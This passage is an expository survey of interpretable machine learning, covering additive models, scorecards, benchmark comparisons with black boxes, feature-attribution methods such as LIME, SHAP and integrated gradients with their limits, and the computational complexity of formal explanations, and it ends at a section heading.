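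f(x) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, far too many to inspect. The algorithm usually fits the single-feature curves first, ranks the pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and keeps only the best few. It fits these pairs in rotation, as it did the curves, using trees that may split on both features. Each pair appears as a heatmap, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution to the score.

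Koike (2026), in *BAM*, doubts that people can read these heatmaps. He finds the pair functions of EBMs and similar models so irregular that practitioners cannot meaningfully check them against what they know of the subject. His alternative restricts each pair function to a smooth, asymmetric hump. On six benchmarks it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pairs. If he is right, some of the trade-off reappears within the additive family, because the terms that add accuracy are also the hardest to check. (Simple curves don't make every question easy either, since proving some facts about an additive model's decisions can take a great deal of computation.)

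A sparse scoring system is simpler still. It assigns a few whole-number points to yes-or-no conditions, as in this invented example for the same lender:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 3 |
| Debt above 10,000 | 2 |
| Income below 30,000 | 1 |
| Less than a year in current job | 1 |

The predicted risk of default is 1/(1 + e^(4 − points)). A borrower whose only risk factors are high debt and low income has 3 points and a risk of 26.9%. A missed payment would bring the total to 6 points and the risk to 88.1%. A loan officer can add up the points without a computer and look up the risk in a table with eight entries.

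A good set of points is harder to find than to use. A typical method minimises the model's prediction error plus a penalty for each condition it uses, and allows only small whole numbers as points. With 20 candidate conditions and values from −5 to 5, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ possible tables. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is quicker but can produce a much worse model. For example, three conditions with weights of 0.4 would all round to zero, although together they add 1.2 to the score. Specialised algorithms avoid rounding errors by searching the possible tables directly, and they rule out large groups of tables without trying each one. Rudin reports that well-optimised scorecards are as accurate as black boxes in many applications, though she co-authored all the studies she cites for this.

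### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example of a reader finding an error in a model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a system that learned rules from the same data produced one stating that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

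Patients with both asthma and pneumonia did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the rule to decide admissions was dangerous because it could have sent these patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low. The researchers decided not to use the networks because they might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed.

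Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with pair terms to the pneumonia data. Its asthma term showed the lower risk, and an expert could remove or redraw that term, whereas a network has no single term to edit.

Finding the error required both a readable model and a reader who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. An equally false but plausible pattern could have gone unnoticed. Removing one term may not eliminate an effect if correlated features carry part of it.

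The case also shows a weakness in the usual way of measuring accuracy, which is to test the model on data set aside at random. The asthmatic patients in that data had also received intensive care, so a model with the false rule would have scored better than one without it. The harm would have appeared only once hospitals changed their treatment in response to the model.

### The cost in accuracy on tabular data

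The readable methods differ in accuracy. Billa and colleagues compared them on 137 regression datasets, where the target is a quantity, and 79 two-class datasets. In each of four rounds, they used half the data for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing. They tried up to 50 settings per method and limited ordinary trees to six levels of tests to keep them readable.

In regression, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), an additive neural network and a sparse polynomial model came next, and plain linear models were among the weakest. In classification, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, did poorly. The results for the other models, including logistic regression and both kinds of tree, overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. The optimised sparse trees took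 about a hundred times as long to train as greedy ones.

This benchmark can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model, because it contains no boosted trees, random forests or ordinary multi-layer networks. It supports Rudin's point that Breiman's comparison was too narrow, at least for regression. A researcher who compares a network only with linear regression may attribute lower accuracy to readability when it results from assuming linear relationships. For classification, the results suggest that flexible curves are often only slightly more accurate than a linear score.

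The results also depend on tuning. An earlier study by the inventors of the additive neural network reported that it could outperform EBMs. Billa and colleagues attribute the difference to a setting in that study that excluded interactions from the EBMs.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison needed to settle the dispute. It tested 16 models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. The models included EBMs, linear and logistic regression, boosted trees, neural networks and three tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables. For a new problem, it takes the labelled cases as part of its input and predicts the new cases without further training. It is even harder to read than a boosted ensemble, since no part of it is a formula fitted to the lender's data.

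Erickson and colleagues tried up to 201 settings for most models and also combined the settings of each model into a weighted average. After this step, the four highest-ranked models were the neural networks TabM and RealMLP and the boosted-tree methods LightGBM and CatBoost. EBMs were not among them. On the 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training cases and 500 features, the foundation model TabPFNv2 beat the other approaches by a large margin. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) reports that a later version, TabPFN 3, handles up to a million training rows.

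These results count against part of Rudin's reply to Breiman, where she wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. TabArena contains real-world prediction tasks and excludes data generated by deterministic functions, so many of its datasets should be noisy in her sense, and neural networks now lead on them.

Her main claim, that readable models perform about as well, is harder to test with this leaderboard because its Elo ratings reflect how often one model beats another, not by how much. A 400-point gap means ten wins for every loss, and a 100-point gap means winning about 64% of the time. A model that won every comparison by a thousandth would get a higher rating than one that won most comparisons by a wide margin. EBMs could therefore rank below the leaders and still be almost as accurate.

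A few comparisons report the size of the gap. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Out of 1,000 pairs, the black box would put about 83 in the wrong order and the additive model about 100.

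The same paper also challenges Rudin's advice. It turns post-hoc explanations into predictors and measures how much less accurate they are than the black box. The loss is small on its datasets, and the paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations shows nearly as much as a readable model would have. Rudin could answer that even when the average loss is small, the explanation and the model still disagree in individual cases, which was her original concern.

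In credit scoring, Schwartz and colleagues found that readable models performed comparably to XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, with 88.5% fewer features. They trained XGBoost on data from the lending platform Lending Club, used a post-hoc method to find its ten most important features, and trained EBMs and another readable model on those ten.

*XNNTab* (2025) reports results less favourable to existing readable models. Its new network, designed to be readable, beat the other readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched the black boxes on several. This implies that the older readable models were less accurate than the black boxes on some of the data, though people who propose a new method have an interest in showing that the alternatives fall short.

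This evidence suggests that on tabular data a well-fitted additive model often loses little or no accuracy, and sometimes loses a modest amount. It doesn't support the general claim that readable models are much less accurate, or that readability never reduces accuracy.

There is also evidence against assuming that users will understand a model because they can see its formula. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested how well people understood models in two public-policy settings. They measured whether participants could anticipate a model's output or identify its most important feature, and asked how well participants felt they understood it. They found that black-box models could be as explainable to these users as readable ones. They suggest that readable models have their own weaknesses as explanations, and that more information about a model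 can confuse people. However, the study covered only two settings, and anticipating outputs is a different task from auditing a model for errors like the asthma rule.

### Images and text

The findings from tables don't carry over to images and text. In a lender's table, "income" means the same thing in every row, but the pixel at a given position in a photograph may belong to a face in one picture and to the sky in the next. A curve relating that pixel's brightness to the model's prediction therefore wouldn't help a reader understand the model.

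Such a model would also be inaccurate. Suppose a classifier has to recognise a shape in black-and-white images, whether the shape is black on white or white on black. Reversing the colours switches each pixel's contribution between its value for black and its value for white. In an additive model, the scores of an image and its reversed copy therefore add up to the same total, whatever the image shows. This is the same obstacle as in exclusive-or, so no additive score over pixels can recognise the shape in both colourings.

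Rudin and her critics agree that neural networks dominate in these fields but disagree about why. Rudin attributes it to the lack of noise. For example, whether a photograph contains a chair has a right answer, so the Rashomon effect may be weak. Crook and colleagues argue that good performance depends on complex combinations of pixels or words, which people have failed to specify by hand despite decades of trying, even for tasks that almost everyone can do. Rudin had suggested that once such patterns were found, experts could build them into readable models. Crook and colleagues doubt this, because people may know what makes a good feature and still be unable to express it in terms of pixels.

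Most examples fit both explanations, since tables tend to be noisy with meaningful features, while images tend to have little noise and single inputs that mean little on their own. Other combinations would separate the explanations. For example, predicting from a scan whether a patient will be alive in five years is a noisy problem with meaningless single inputs. If noise is what matters, a simple model should do about as well as a network on this problem. But the simple model would first need readable features, such as the size of a tumour, and if a network has to measure these, part of the system is opaque again.

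### A comparison that would settle the dispute

Much of the data needed for a better test on tabular data already exists. TabArena stores every method's predictions on identical splits of the data. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) uses a later version of TabArena that includes both EBMs and newer foundation models such as TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. Researchers could use such records to report how much less accurate the best readable model is on each dataset, with a margin of error, instead of how often other models beat it.

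The researchers would have to define "readable" before looking at the results, for instance as at most 20 curves and five pair terms, or a scorecard with ten conditions. Without a limit, an EBM could keep adding pairs until it matched a boosted ensemble and nobody could read it. They should also include optimised trees and scoring systems, since Rudin's claim covers both and TabArena's original 16 models include neither. To test her explanation, they could sort the datasets by noise. If she is right, the gap should shrink as noise increases.

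A fair comparison should also give both kinds of model equal development time. Crook and colleagues propose adding time to the trade-off between performance and explainability, because more time can improve both. They point out that even if a good simple model exists, it may take a long time to find, and that finding an optimal decision tree is computationally hard in general. Rudin compares readable models that experts have refined over many rounds with black boxes explained by standard tools. A fair test would give one team a fixed number of weeks to build a readable model, and another team the same time to build a black box and study it with any methods it chooses.

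Finally, the researchers would need to plant errors like the asthma rule in the training data and test both models on data from after their deployment, or from another hospital or bank. They could then count how many errors each team found and corrected, and compare the models' accuracy after the corrections.

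## Explanation as a score for each feature

People who keep a black box and explain it afterwards often use feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Suppose a lender's network gives an applicant a score of 2, while the average applicant gets 0.5. An attribution might assign +2.1 to income, −0.9 to debt and +0.3 to payment record, which add up to the difference of 1.5. On this view, these contributions explain the decision.

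An additive model provides such a list directly, because the height of each curve at the applicant's value is that feature's score. But the lender then has to use an additive model. Supporters of attribution want the lender to be able to choose whichever model predicts best, replace it later, and still give applicants explanations in the same format. Attribution also works for images, where additive models over pixels fail.

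Some evidence suggests that people can use such explanations. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) tested several formats on machine-learning practitioners. Large trees overwhelmed them, and they distrusted linear explanations as too simple, but they could use additive ones for various tasks. The additive explanations were curves describing a whole model, so the study is only indirect evidence for scores that explain single decisions.

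### A linear model around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, relies on the fact that a complicated function can look nearly linear close to a single case. To explain the output for a case x, the algorithm

1. draws several thousand artificial cases by randomly changing the features of x;
2. runs the black box on each of them;
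3. gives each artificial case z a weight that shrinks with its distance from x, typically exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood;
4. fits a linear model to the black box's outputs, with errors on heavily weighted cases counting most, and often keeps only a few features;
5. reports the weights of the linear model.

The procedure uses only the model's outputs, but its result depends on the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose a model's score is flat up to a debt of 10,000 and then falls by 1 for every additional 1,000, and an applicant owes 9,000. If the artificial cases lie between 8,500 and 9,500, the procedure gives debt a weight of zero. If they are spread evenly from 5,000 to 13,000 and count equally, the weight is about −0.32 per 1,000, because the wider range includes part of the drop. The zero weight is accurate for small changes in debt,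 but it would mislead an applicant thinking of borrowing another 3,000, which would lower the score by 2.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. The explanation method SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, builds on his approach to divide a model's output among its features.

The calculation needs an output for situations in which only some features are known. Let S be the set of known features. The usual definition keeps these at the applicant's values, draws the others from a reference distribution, such as the lender's past applicants, and averages the model's outputs. Call this average v(S). With p features, the score of feature i is

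φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature i becomes known after those in S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all p features arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes on its arrival.

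Four axioms lead to this formula:

- Efficiency, also called completeness: the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference distribution.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same change to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores, and multiplying a model by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant.

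Shapley proved that no other scoring rule satisfies all four axioms for every v. His proof writes v as a sum of simple games, each of which has a fixed value when every member of a certain group is present and zero otherwise. In such a game, features outside the group score zero by the dummy axiom, and features in the group share the value equally by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, a feature's score for v is the sum of its scores in these games. If the reference distribution treats the features as independent, the values of the games are the separate effects and interactions from the decomposition of AND. A feature's score is then all of its separate effect, plus half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

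The AND function at the input (1,1) illustrates the calculation. As before, the two features are independent, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. The average output is 1/4 when neither feature is known, 1/2 when only one is known to be 1, and 1 when both are.

| Order of arrival | Average output | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
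| Mean of both orders | | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The feature added last gets credit for the interaction (1/4) as well as its separate effect (1/4). Averaging over the two orders gives each feature its separate effect plus half the interaction, or 3/8. The two scores add up to 3/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 1/4.

Exact calculation quickly becomes slow as features are added, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. KernelSHAP approximates the values by sampling subsets and fitting a linear model to v, much as LIME fits one to the classifier's outputs. Lundberg and Lee weighted the subsets so that fitting to all of them would give the exact Shapley values. For tree ensembles, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP computes exact values from the structure of the trees.

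Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, suits networks because their gradients are quick to compute. The user picks a baseline input x′, often all zeros. For each feature, the algorithm averages the slope of the output with respect to that feature along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies the average by the feature's change: IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows why the slope at x alone is not enough. The function 1 − e^(−5x) rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has levelled off. Integrated gradients gives the feature the full 0.993.

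### The role of the reference distribution

Shapley values and integrated gradients compare a case with other inputs, and choosing different inputs can change the scores a great deal. Suppose a lender grants a loan only to applicants who have a steady job (x₁ = 1) and no missed payments (x₂ = 1), which is the AND function again. The lender compares an applicant who meets both conditions first with a population in which each condition holds for half of the people, then with one in which 90% have a steady job. The conditions are independent in both populations.

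| Share with steady job | Share with no missed payments | Average output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

The model and the applicant are unchanged, but when nine out of ten people have a steady job, having one hardly distinguishes this applicant, so most of the credit goes to the payment record. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example for integrated gradients. For the product x₁x₂ at (1,1), the scores are both 1/2 with a baseline of (0,0), but 0 and 1 with a baseline of (1,0), where only x₂ differs from its baseline value.

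Features that depend on one another raise a further problem. The usual definition of v(S) draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which can produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. An alternative definition draws them only from cases that match the known features. This keeps the combinations realistic, but a feature the model ignores can get a non-zero score because it is correlated with one the model uses. The two definitions agree when the features are independent.

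Methods can differ even more when features interact. Tan and colleagues point out that no single additive explanation perfectly represents a non-additive model, and that each method distributes the interactions in its own way. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may come from differences in what the methods measure rather than from errors.

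### Tests against known answers

Errors in an explanation are easier to find when researchers know what each term of the model contributes. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 random formulas with 2 to 1,024 features. Each formula was a sum of terms, some of which combined two or three features. They also trained additive models and additive neural networks on real data.

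Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explainers: LIME, SHAP, a version of SHAP for dependent features, partial dependence plots (which track the average output as one feature changes) and MAPLE (which uses a tree ensemble to fit local linear models). These methods score each feature separately, but a formula may contain a term that depends on two features together, such as income and debt. The researchers therefore grouped terms and scores that share features, and compared the sum of the scores in each group with the group's true contribution.

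The table shows the results on real data for LIME and SHAP. The error is the cosine distance between the explainer's contributions and the true ones. It is 0 if the two sets of contributions are proportional, with all signs correct, and 1 if they are orthogonal.

| Prediction task | Model | Error of LIME | Error of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Additive model | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| House prices | Additive network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
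| Reoffending | Additive model | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Reoffending | Additive network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity credit | Additive model | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home-equity credit | Additive network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP was nearly exact on the tabular data. On the random formulas, however, all five explainers got worse as the number of features and the number and size of the interactions grew. Some often produced no explanation. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, and LIME for only 39%. Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no". They add that ordinary networks contain more and larger interactions than their test models, so an explainer that does poorly on the test models is unlikely to do well on ordinary networks.

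The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, which estimates slopes. If a model contains the term x², that term contributes 1 at x = 1, but its slope there is 2. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply LIME's weight by the feature's value, which here gives 2, and this counts as an error even if LIME's estimate of the slope is exact. They also ran the explainers largely on default settings.

For SHAP, the test mainly measures how well the software approximates the Shapley values. The groups share no features, so by efficiency and linearity the exact scores in a group add up to the group's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back, so exact values would always pass. SHAP's errors must therefore come from approximations, such as replacing the reference data with a summary of 100 cases. The test also doesn't check whether a method divides an interaction sensibly. For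 AND at (1,1), a method would pass whether it gave the entire 3/4 to x₁ or 3/8 to each feature.

### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

Even exact scores leave a lot open. The four models below take two yes-or-no features, and all four inputs are equally common.

| Model | Output at (1,1) | Output at (1,0) and (0,1) | Output at (0,0) | Shapley values at (1,1) | Change at (1,1) if x₁ becomes 0 |
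|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/8, 3/8 | −1 |
| Additive model | 1 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 3/8, 3/8 | −3/4 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3/8, 3/8 | 0 |
| Model D | 1 | 2 | −4 | 3/8, 3/8 | +1 |

Without x₁, the output would fall in AND and the additive model, stay the same in model C, and double in model D. All four models give x₁ a score of +3/8, which many readers would take to mean that the output would fall without it. Someone who sees only the output, the average and the scores can't tell which of the four models produced them.

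*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attributions to decide whether a small increase in income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The rule has a lowest probability of being right among models in which the score would rise, and another among models in which it would fall. The theorem implies that these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves.

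The result assumes that the class of models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the applicant doesn't determine its behaviour further away, which is easily true of neural networks. It also assumes that the reference distribution includes inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

A model with one feature shows why this is enough. By completeness, the score of income is the model's output for the applicant minus its average output. If the function slopes upwards around the applicant's income, we can leave it unchanged there and raise it for distant incomes. This raises the average and can lower the score to any value, including a negative one. We can do the same to a function that slopes downwards around the applicant's income, until both models give income the same score. A rule that uses only the score must then treat both models the same way, so the more often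 it is right about the slope of one, the more often it is wrong about the other. Linearity extends the argument to additive models with many features, where Shapley values and integrated gradients score each feature from its own curve.

The theorem does not apply to LDA because the slope of LDA's score is the same everywhere. In a linear score, the Shapley value of income is the weight on income times the difference between the applicant's income and the average income. Anyone who knows both incomes can divide the Shapley value by this difference to recover the weight, unless the incomes are equal.

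The theorem shows that completeness and linearity aren't enough to rule out misleading attributions. It is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are misleading for most trained networks. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the problem affects several common uses of attribution: describing a model's local behaviour, finding features that a model shouldn't rely on, and advising people on how to get a different decision.

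### Scores as statistics with a stated question

Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg address the same weakness using additive models. Their n-Shapley values, published in 2023, also score groups of up to n features, and recover a model faithfully if n is at least the size of its largest interaction. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who heard von Luxburg present this work at the NeurIPS conference that year, reported the drawback that the guarantees are useful for simple models, which hardly need explaining. With 50 features and interactions of up to three, a full explanation has 20,875 terms, which ordinary Shapley values compress into 50 numbers.

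The underlying objection is that a score informs readers only if they know what it rules out about the function. In LDA, the score of income leaves only one possible weight, so a reader can work out the effect of any change in income. In the table of four models, x₁ can have a score of 3/8 even if the applicant would do better without it.

Von Luxburg also distinguished between cooperative contexts and adversarial ones, in which the party giving the explanation has no interest in its accuracy. A lender that has to justify refusing a loan can try different methods, settings and reference distributions until the scores look harmless, and all of those scores might be correct by some definition.

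One reply is to treat attributions as statistics. A town's average income reveals little about any one household, but it is still useful because people know what it is an average of. An attribution would likewise be reported with a statement of what it measures. LIME measures the feature's slope in the best linear fit within a neighbourhood of a stated width. A Shapley value measures how much the average output changes when the feature becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features could become known, given a stated reference distribution. Integrated gradients measure how much of the change in output from a stated baseline builds up through the feature along a straight line to the input. None of these methods measures whether the feature is itself related to the class, so a suppressor variable, which is not, can still receive a nonzero attribution.

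Sarpong and Commey turn this attitude into a reporting standard. They classify attribution methods by five choices:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be unknown;
- the reference with which the method compares the case;
- the path from the reference to the case;
- the perturbation distribution, which determines the altered inputs the method tries;
- the conservation rule, which some methods use to pass a fixed total backwards through a network's layers.

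In their ten-item checklist, they ask researchers to report such assumptions along with the scores. They criticize researchers who don't state the baseline or who present one set of scores as the only correct one, but they don't consider it a flaw in a method that its scores depend on the baseline.

Such a standard would settle the disagreement over the steady job, which scored 0.375 in one population and 0.075 in the other. It would also make it harder for a lender to pick a convenient reference distribution unnoticed. But it couldn't distinguish the four models in the table, which have the same value function, reference distribution and scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task, which they find can outperform more complex attribution methods. For example, if an applicant asks whether paying off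 2,000 of debt would secure the loan, the lender can run the network again with the lower debt.

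## Explanation as a provable statement about a decision

Rerunning the lender's model shows what it would decide in one altered case, but some questions concern many cases at once, such as whether the lender would have granted the loan regardless of the applicant's savings, or whether any single change could have led to a refusal. Researchers in formal explainable AI hold that an explanation should answer such a question and include a proof that the answer is true of the model.

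### Three statements about one decision

Suppose a lender gives 3 points for a steady job (x₁), 2 for a record without missed payments (x₂) and 1 for savings (x₃). Each feature is 0 or 1, and the lender grants the loan if

3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3.5

An applicant with all three, the input (1,1,1), has 6 points and gets the loan.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose present values fix the decision whatever values the other features take. Formally, S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if every input z that agrees with x on S has f(z) = f(x). The job and the payment record, {1,2}, form a sufficient reason because they guarantee 5 points with or without savings. The job and the savings, {1,3}, form another because they guarantee at least 4 points. These are the smallest sufficient reasons, since the job alone guarantees only 3 points, as do the payment record and savings together.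 The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but a useless one, so researchers look for small sets.

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to alter the decision. Losing the job leaves 3 points and leads to a refusal, so {1} is a contrastive reason. Changing x₂ or x₃ alone makes no difference, but changing both does, so {2,3} is another. Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive reason could alter the decision while the values that are supposed to guarantee it stayed the same.

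The third statement is a completion count, the number of ways of filling in the remaining features that give a positive decision when the values of some features are fixed. If only x₁ is fixed at 1, the four completions have 3, 4, 5 and 6 points, and three of them are positive. The chance of a loan is then 75% if the other two features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### Ranking families by the difficulty of the questions

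With three yes-or-no features, anyone can check these statements by listing all eight inputs. Fifty such features give about 10¹⁵ inputs, so a program needs a faster method, and whether one exists depends on the family of models. Barceló and colleagues use this to rank the families. For a given question, they consider one family more interpretable than another if answering the question for that family falls into a lower class of computational difficulty.

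The easiest class is polynomial time, in which the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The harder classes correspond closely to questions about a multi-layer network:

- Can changing at most k features alter the decision? A proposed change is easy to check by running the network once, but finding one may take a very long search. Problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check form the class NP.
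- Is this set a sufficient reason? Here a single counterexample is easy to check, but showing that none exists may be hard. This is the mirror-image class, coNP.
- Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? Even after someone proposes a set, checking it is a coNP problem. This places the question one level higher, in a class called Σ₂ᵖ.
- How many completions are positive? Counting the solutions of an easily checked problem belongs to the class #P, which most computer scientists think is harder still.

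A problem in a class is "complete" for that class if it is as hard as any other problem in the class. Nearly all computer scientists assume that the harder classes lie outside polynomial time, and the rankings depend on this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

Barceló and colleagues studied three families of classifiers with yes-or-no features: free binary decision diagrams, perceptrons, and multi-layer networks with ReLU units. A free binary decision diagram is a generalised decision tree whose branches may rejoin and whose paths never test a feature twice. A perceptron's decisions have the same linear form as LDA's.

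| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multi-layer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes alter the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions are positive? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

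Questions about networks are never easier to answer than the same questions about linear models or trees, which agrees with the informal scale from transparent to opaque. The order of linear models and trees depends on the question, since finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models and counting is easier for trees.

The lender's rule shows why smallest sufficient reasons are easy to find in a linear model. The applicant has 6 points, 2.5 more than necessary, and changes to x₁, x₂ and x₃ could remove at most 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when the possible losses from all the features outside it total no more than 2.5. A program can therefore fix the features with the largest possible losses first and stop when the rest total 2.5 or less. Fixing x₁ leaves a possible loss of 3, which is too much, and fixing x₂ as well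 leaves 1, which is safe. No smaller set would work, because replacing a fixed feature with one that has a smaller possible loss only increases the remaining total.

In a tree, a feature has no single possible loss, since its effect depends on the branch. The path to a leaf is always a sufficient reason, but it may not be the smallest. For example, a tree might test income first and then debt, granting the loan in both branches if debt is low and checking savings only if income is low and debt is high. The path for an applicant with high income and low debt includes both features, although low debt alone is enough. Finding the smallest reason means looking for such redundancies across the whole tree, and Barceló and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete even for ordinary trees.

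Counting reverses the order because a tree sorts inputs into separate leaves, so a program can count the completions that reach each positive leaf and add them up. For a linear model, it has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, and these are not grouped in advance. This is hard only when the weights have many digits. If they are small whole numbers, as in the lender's rule, a program can go through the features one by one and tally how many combinations produce each total. Barceló and colleagues also show that a program can closely approximate the count for any perceptron in polynomial time, which is not possible for networks under standard assumptions.

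They also find some support for the belief that deeper networks are harder to explain. They prove that 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 36-layer networks with respect to the smallest change that alters a decision. The proof limits the precision of the weights and uses finer classes than those in the table, which are too coarse to show the difference because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. This result also depends on an unproved assumption about the finer classes.

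### Combinations of simple models

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vote between two linear models can be much harder to explain than a single linear model, even though each is transparent on its own. With two models, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete and finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-complete. With five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for a neural network.

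The proof for two models uses the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target. Suppose one linear model votes yes if a weighted sum is at least 16 and the other votes yes if the same sum is at most 16. If a positive decision requires both votes, it occurs only when the sum is exactly 16, so finding an input with a positive decision means solving a subset-sum problem. The construction requires voting because averaging the two scores would produce another linear score.

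If the number of trees is fixed, a program can check sufficient reasons, find the smallest contrastive reason, count completions and compute Shapley values in polynomial time by going through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which is manageable, but 100 such trees have 10²⁰⁰. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains NP-hard, as it is for a single tree. Making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty if their number can grow, so Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter, even though each shallow tree is easier to read.

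The sorting method for linear models also works, in principle, for additive models. A program finds how far each feature's curve could drop below its present height, sorts the features by that drop and fixes those with the largest drops first. The hard part is finding the lowest point of each curve. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty depends on the values a feature can take and on how the curve is built.

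| Possible values of a feature | Curves | Smallest sufficient and contrastive reasons | Can a feature ever affect the decision? | Shapley values of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short fixed list | Any | Polynomial | Hard | Polynomial |
| A wide range of discrete values | Splines | Polynomial | Hard | Polynomial |
| A wide range of discrete values | Networks or boosted trees | Hard | Hard | Hard |
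| Continuous | Splines | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Continuous | Networks or boosted trees | Hard | Hard | Hard |

If a feature has a short list of values, a program can try them all. If the curve is a spline, joined from simple polynomials, calculus gives its lowest point, but a curve computed by a network can dip almost anywhere. The result for boosted trees probably matters less in practice, because a curve built from one-feature trees changes only at their cut-offs, and a program can list its values between them. Analysts also often sort features into bins before training, which moves a model into the easy first row.

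The fourth column shows that reading weights can be misleading. In the rule 3x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.5 with 0/1 features, x₃ has a weight of 1 but never changes a decision, because the total is at most 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 0 and at least 3 otherwise. This is easy to check for three features, but deciding whether a feature never changes a decision is coNP-complete in general, even when every feature is binary.

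The Shapley column refers to the score, before the threshold is applied. Computing Shapley values for the thresholded decision is #P-complete in all five rows. So a lender can quickly compute how much each feature contributed to an applicant's score, but may be unable to compute exactly how much each contributed to the refusal.

### Proofs for neural additive models

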